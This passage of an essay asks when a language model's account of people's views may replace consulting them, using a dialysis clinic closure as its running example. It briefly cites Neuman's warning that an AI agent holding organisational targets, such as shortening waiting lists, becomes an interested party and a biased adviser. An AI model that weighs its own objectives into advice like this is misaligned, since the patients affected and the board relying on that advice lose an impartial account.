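Reporting people's views may not require even cognitive empathy, since questionnaire answers can be counted correctly without it. A model can also predict the shopkeeper's choice accurately without feeling anything, whether or not it must understand his reasons.

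Deciding for the shopkeeper requires more, because he can no longer object. His surrogate has to notice if a treatment that seemed right in theory is making him miserable, and keep pressing the doctors about it. Empathic concern motivates a wife or daughter to do this. A model might imitate some of this vigilance for problems its developers anticipated, but a person who cares about him has a reason to look for problems nobody anticipated.

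Comfort depends most on the recipient. Rubin and colleagues distinguish people who want practical ways of coping from people who want human connection, and note that the main reason people call crisis lines is to have someone to talk to. A model could help the driver write his complaint or explain home dialysis to him at two in the morning. But if he wants to know that someone at the hospital is sorry, he has to hear it from a person who is sorry.

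## When may a model's account replace hearing from the people affected?

An accurate model would remove the most obvious reason for asking people what they think. If a hospital board was considering closing its evening dialysis clinic, and a model could predict exactly how each of the forty patients would answer a questionnaire, the board would learn nothing new by sending one. It might then conclude that it had consulted the patients about the closure. No model is that accurate, but imagining one makes it easier to see what consultation does besides gather answers.

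### What people do besides answer questions

A questionnaire records what someone thinks before anyone has replied to them. At a meeting, the bus driver might hear how long people on the waiting lists have been in pain and soften his opposition. He might also offer to start his sessions an hour later if the hospital kept the clinic open for two more years. Another patient might refuse to discuss daytime sessions until the board published its figures. A carer might ask why the daytime unit couldn't stay open until nine, an option nobody had considered and one that could end the dispute.

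A good enough model might predict all of this, including the carer's question, but people are not bound by offers they are only predicted to make. If a program correctly predicts that you would sell your house for a certain sum, a buyer with that sum still has no claim on the house until you agree. Likewise, predicting that the driver would accept a later start does not commit him to it, and neither side can hold the other to a bargain that exists only in a simulation.

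Unlike an elected spokeswoman, a model could not make such a bargain on the patients' behalf, however accurate it was, because the patients never authorised the model and could not hold it to account.

Researchers have had a similar argument about whether models can replace study participants. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to do so, 13 of them papers and three commercial products. The reasons given included speed (14 proposals), lower cost (8), more diverse data (8) and protecting participants from harm (6). Agnew and colleagues accept that better technology may overcome some objections, such as that models invent facts or reflect attitudes people no longer hold. Their deeper objection is that models lack participants' power to withhold data, drop out, complain, resist, or report unethical research to a regulator or a newspaper.

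Agnew and colleagues take their idea of participation from Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about public planning and thought that real participation must give power to people who have little. By that standard, simulating women or ethnic minorities to make a dataset more diverse excludes them a second time. The standard also counts against much real consultation. For example, patients gain no power by attending a meeting about closing a clinic if the board has already decided to close it.

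Monti sets out a further reason Habermas had for insisting on real discussion. People interpret their needs through values they share with others, so each person's description of their own interests should be open to others' criticism. Only a joint process can show the participants that they have become convinced together. A simulated meeting might correctly predict that discussion would persuade the patients to accept a later start. But the patients would not have had that discussion, so they could be as opposed as before when the new timetable was introduced.

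Monti, who writes about chatbots as conversation partners rather than stand-ins, also worries that as models supply more of the words people use to judge what matters, whoever controls the models gains power over public discussion without being accountable to the public. Something similar could happen on a small scale at the hospital. If a model's summaries always call the effect on patients "inconvenience", a patient who would lose his job has to dispute that word before he can make his case.

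### Speaking for others

Accuracy doesn't settle who should speak. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote in the first person about the lives of Native Canadian women. In 1988, Native writers at a book fair in Montreal asked her to step aside because her books were disempowering Native authors, and she agreed. They objected to the books' effects, not her intentions, so more accurate books would not have met their complaint.

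Alcoff gives two reasons for caution about speaking for others. A speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what they say, and privileged people who speak for less privileged people have often made the oppression of those people worse. She still rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, because staying silent leaves the prevailing views in place. In her example, a theorist invited to discuss the politics of postmodernism announced that as a white man he could not speak for feminist or postcolonial perspectives, and lectured on architecture instead.

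Alcoff thinks more highly of Rigoberta Menchú, who spoke for Guatemala's Indigenous communities and took steps to make doing so less dangerous. She learned Spanish so that her people would not have to rely on translators. Landowners or the government had paid some translators to mistranslate.

Someone with permission to speak for another person must still interpret what that person wants, as Alcoff's partner had to when speaking for her in a hospital delivery room at her request. So a patient who authorises an AI agent to speak for them, just as users of the Habermolt website authorise agents, needs a chance to correct it.

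Alcoff suggests four checks for anyone about to speak for others. The board would ask why it wants a simulation when it could hold a meeting, how its own position has shaped the prompt, who will be accountable to the patients for the result, and what effects the account will have once people use it. She treats the last check as central. A page of simulated objections could pass or fail it, depending on whether the board responds by inviting the patients or uses the page as a reason not to.

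### Wronging someone as a knower

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in 2007 that ignoring what people know can wrong them as well as lead to worse decisions. She defined testimonial injustice as a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower" (quoted in *The Inconsistency Critique*, 2026). In the central case, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Fricker also included cases where nobody asks the person at all because of prejudice.

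A board that simulates its patients does not necessarily commit this wrong. If it simulates everyone because it is short of time, prejudice may play no part. The board's choice is more suspicious if it interviews the kidney specialists in person and simulates only the patients because it assumes patients have nothing to add. Comparing whom a board interviews with whom it simulates is therefore a useful check.

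A related wrong can occur without prejudice. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists epistemic objectification, which means treating a person as a mere source of information and ignoring their perspective, reasons and standing. The board can do this with a questionnaire too, but a digital twin makes it easier because the board can keep extracting answers without ever meeting the driver.

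A highly accurate model could also make the board less willing to believe the driver. If he said he could not manage daytime sessions, a member might reply that the model is right 95% of the time and predicts that he could. That figure is an average over many people and questions, so it is a poor reason to doubt what he says about his reasons or how tired he is now. His forecast of how he would cope next year is more open to question, since people often underestimate how well they will adapt. But the board should raise any such doubt with him so that he can reply.

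The same list includes epistemic exploitation, which means overburdening marginalised people with the work of explaining themselves. This is some reason to use models. A patient who has described her exhaustion to five committees may welcome help with the sixth. In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), eight LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan helped design a chatbot that finds relevant resources, compares experiences and helps users word their replies. They wanted it to be a collaborator rather than a proxy, so that they would still interpret their own lives. The group was small, but a hospital could easily copy the idea by offering the model to patients who want help writing to the board.

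### The case for imagining other people

Those who insist on real discussion have to explain how it could include everyone. If each person spoke for five minutes, a meeting of a thousand people would last 83 hours without breaks, and a meeting of a million would last more than nine years. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposes in *Reflective Democracy* that much of the deliberation should happen inside people's heads. Citizens would imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about, and ask, "What would they say about this proposal?"

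There is some evidence that much of the change in people's views during deliberation already comes from private thought. In *When Does Deliberation Begin*, Goodin and Niemeyer found that members of a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue changed their attitudes more while taking in information than during the formal discussion. *Sortition and the need for Internal Deliberation*, a draft conference paper on randomly selected citizens, goes further and suggests that "talking is bad and imagining is good", though its experimental results are tentative.

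Defenders of simulation can add that the realistic alternative is often no consultation at all, or consultation that reaches the wrong people. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, tested a tool that helps residents prepare for public meetings about data centres. One of the 15 participants noticed that the residents' comments in the tool probably came only from English speakers, and wanted to delay the decision until others had given their views. Similarly, a hospital meeting at seven in the evening would miss every patient who was on a machine at that time.

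Human representatives make mistakes too. Relatives predict patients' treatment choices correctly only about two thirds of the time. Salkin notes in *Speaking for Others* that a group may be unable to get rid of an informal representative it would never have picked. But she argues in *Democracy within, justice without* that such representation can be vital to groups with no other say. According to Stanford University, she also warns that expecting members of marginalised groups to do all the explaining can burden them unfairly. If an unelected and sometimes mistaken person may speak for a group because having no one speak for it would be worse, it seems arbitrary to rule out a model that makes fewer mistakes.

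This is a good argument for using a model when the people affected would otherwise not be heard at all. It is a weaker argument for imagining people's views instead of talking to them. The change in the jurors' attitudes doesn't show that they had become better at judging what other people think. In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, imagining someone else's perspective did not reliably improve accuracy, while talking to the person did. The jurors also had new information to think about, and someone has to get information about the evening patients from the patients themselves. Talking to all forty for five minutes each would take less than three and a half hours.

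### Testing the view from everywhere

Goodin's citizens would each imagine a few other people. Neuman proposes that a language model might approach impartiality because its training covers many more standpoints. But a model's judgments could look impartial for four reasons. It might apply principles that do not depend on who benefits. It might average the opinions in its training text, or repeat the norms of educated professionals who write in English. Or its developers might have trained it to use the language of fairness and inclusion. Any of these could lead to the same recommendation about the clinic.

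Neuman suggests several tests to tell them apart. Researchers would ask a model for a decision without giving it an identity, then as an employer or a worker, and then from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. They would also replace real groups with invented ones, such as Orins and Belans, described only by facts such as their number, income and health. If the decision changed when researchers restored the familiar labels and kept the facts the same, the model would be responding to the labels.

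Another test makes a historically dominant group the worst off, to see whether the model favours whoever is actually disadvantaged. Researchers would also compare pretrained models with their further-trained versions to find out at which stage of training any impartiality appears.

The veil test needs careful wording. Suppose that closing a clinic would cost each of 40 Orins five points of well-being and give each of 400 Belans one point. If the model could turn out to be any one of these 440 people, the expected value of closing is

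(40/440)(−5) + (400/440)(1) ≈ +0.45

If it has an equal chance of belonging to either group, the expected value is

½(−5) + ½(1) = −2

A model that maximised expected well-being would close the clinic in the first case and keep it open in the second, without favouring anyone. Rawls's priority for the worst off would keep it open in both if the Orins are the worst off. Neuman wants one version of the test to give an equal chance of becoming each person and another to weight the chances by population. An equal chance of becoming each person already weights groups by population, so the first version would have to mean an equal chance of belonging to each group.

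Neuman promises data in the abstract, but the paper reports no results. Passing every test would show only that a model consistently treats people as the prompt describes them. Those descriptions could still be wrong, and some standpoints may be almost absent from the model. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined the filters that remove text before training and the guardrails that screen a model in use. All of them flagged content about marginalised groups too often, particularly mentions of transgender people and women. Human evaluators would have kept most of what the systems removed.

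Developers could add more writing by underrepresented groups, but they would have to decide how much weight to give each group, and Neuman accepts that no neutral answer exists. A model's impartiality could also depend on its job. Neuman warns that an agent with long-term goals in an organisation may become another interested party. For example, a model that also runs the hospital's scheduling and has a target of shortening waiting lists would be a poor judge of whether to close the clinic.

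Neuman therefore gives models only an advisory role. Asking a model what a community would say, which Neuman calls "technocratic ventriloquism", does not meet a government's duty to consult that community. The people affected should be able to correct the model's account of them, dispute how it weighs their interests, and take part in the institutions that act on its advice.

### When asking is easy, costly or impossible

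How far a model's account may go depends on how hard it is to hear from the people themselves.

| Situation | At the clinic | What a model may do | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking is easy | Evening patients, carers and nurses | Suggest questions and help people write | Their own replies |
| Asking is costly | Hundreds of people on waiting lists, and bereaved relatives | Give a provisional account | Replies from a sample, and a chance to object |
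| Asking is impossible | People not yet born who will need dialysis | Suggest interests that an advocate might miss | An opposing advocate, and the record of past forecasts |

In the first situation, the model's account should not replace anyone's. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly concludes that models can complement human participants in research but not replace them. In an emergency, the first situation may no longer apply. If a burst pipe closed the clinic tonight, the staff could use a model's guess about who most needs help with transport, then ring the patients in the morning.

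If asking everyone costs too much, the board should usually ask fewer people rather than no one. It could write to 30 randomly chosen people on the waiting lists and use the model to suggest what their replies might have missed. Sometimes asking would hurt the people asked. The board may want to know what happens when patients start missing sessions, but questioning the relatives of someone who died as a result could be cruel. Of the reasons for substitution in Agnew and colleagues' review, protecting people from harm is the best. They add, however, that people may want to give up their part in a process, and that the organisers should ask them whether they do. The board could send each family a short letter and let them choose.

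### Those who cannot answer

Goodin discusses excluded interests and mute interests in separate chapters. Excluded people could speak for themselves, but nobody has let them into the deliberation, and a model's account may make it easier to keep them out. Infants, animals and future people have mute interests. They can't give an account of their own, so a model's account doesn't displace one.

Some affected parties, such as babies and future generations, cannot authorise anyone to speak for them, so a lack of authorisation counts equally against a model and a human advocate. A court can appoint a guardian for a baby, and Wales has a commissioner for future generations, but their authority comes from the court or the legislature. A human advocate is more accountable than a model, because the body that appointed the advocate can question and dismiss them. If a model is used instead, that body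 can hold only the people who chose and used it responsible. An advocate can also visit a farm or a hospital ward and notice something that nobody wrote down.

Models also have advantages over human advocates, whose careers and convictions may bias their account of what a baby or an animal needs. A model reflects its developers' choices, but anyone with access can rerun it with one fact changed and see whether its advice changes, which isn't possible with an advocate who remembers the first hearing.

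The evidence that could correct either one depends on who is being represented. A baby cries and flinches, and adults who had the same treatment as babies can say how it turned out. Animals can't give such an account, but researchers can measure how hard a hen will push to reach a nest. Future people provide no evidence of their own, so the best substitute is to ask people living with the results of similar decisions made decades ago and to check how accurate earlier forecasts were. The shopkeeper can't follow a discussion of his treatment, but he can still show distress, and whoever decides for him can check a prediction against that.

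Having personas with opposing views respond to each other can also help. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues gave their tool two personas, a corporate executive and an environmental advocate, and told both to use the same retrieved evidence. Alone, the executive persona answered 23 of 27 parts of the test questions, because it left out evidence that did not suit its side. When the two personas responded to each other, their exchanges covered 26 or 27. But both personas ran on the same model, so neither would be likely to catch the model's own mistakes. One participant nevertheless treated agreement between them as a sign that a claim was credible. Pairing a model with an opposing human advocate would be better, because the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

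### Does cheap simulation make real consultation rarer?

A board that already has a model's account of stakeholders' views has less reason to pay to consult the stakeholders themselves. Agnew and colleagues found that speed and cost were common motives in the proposals they reviewed, which suggests that some people want models so that they can ask fewer humans. This is evidence of intentions, but it doesn't show what organisations do once they have the tool.

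The data-centre study offers some evidence about how personas affect attention. Participants acted as residents and spent eight minutes with each of three versions of the tool. The first had a map, documents and real residents' comments. The second added a chatbot, and the third added the two personas and notices about missing evidence. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues counted 47 engagements with local evidence, such as the residents' comments, in the version with personas, compared with 74 and 71 in the other versions. Participants checked claims more often with the personas, 21 times compared with 5 and 12, so the lower engagement was not simply carelessness.

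The researchers treat these counts as descriptive and say that the question needs a direct study. The third version differed in more than the personas, and the eight-minute limit meant that any time spent on an invented executive left less for real neighbours. The result fits the worry that simulated voices draw attention away from real ones, but it doesn't show that organisations with such tools hold fewer meetings. Researchers could test this by counting how many people similar hospitals consult before and after some of them adopt a model.

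Using a model's account could also lead a board to talk to more patients, if it spent the time saved on those conversations. This is more likely if the board's rules require it. The hospital could insist that any paper containing a model's account state how many of the people described the board has asked, and why it has not asked the rest. The board would struggle to justify not asking the forty evening patients.
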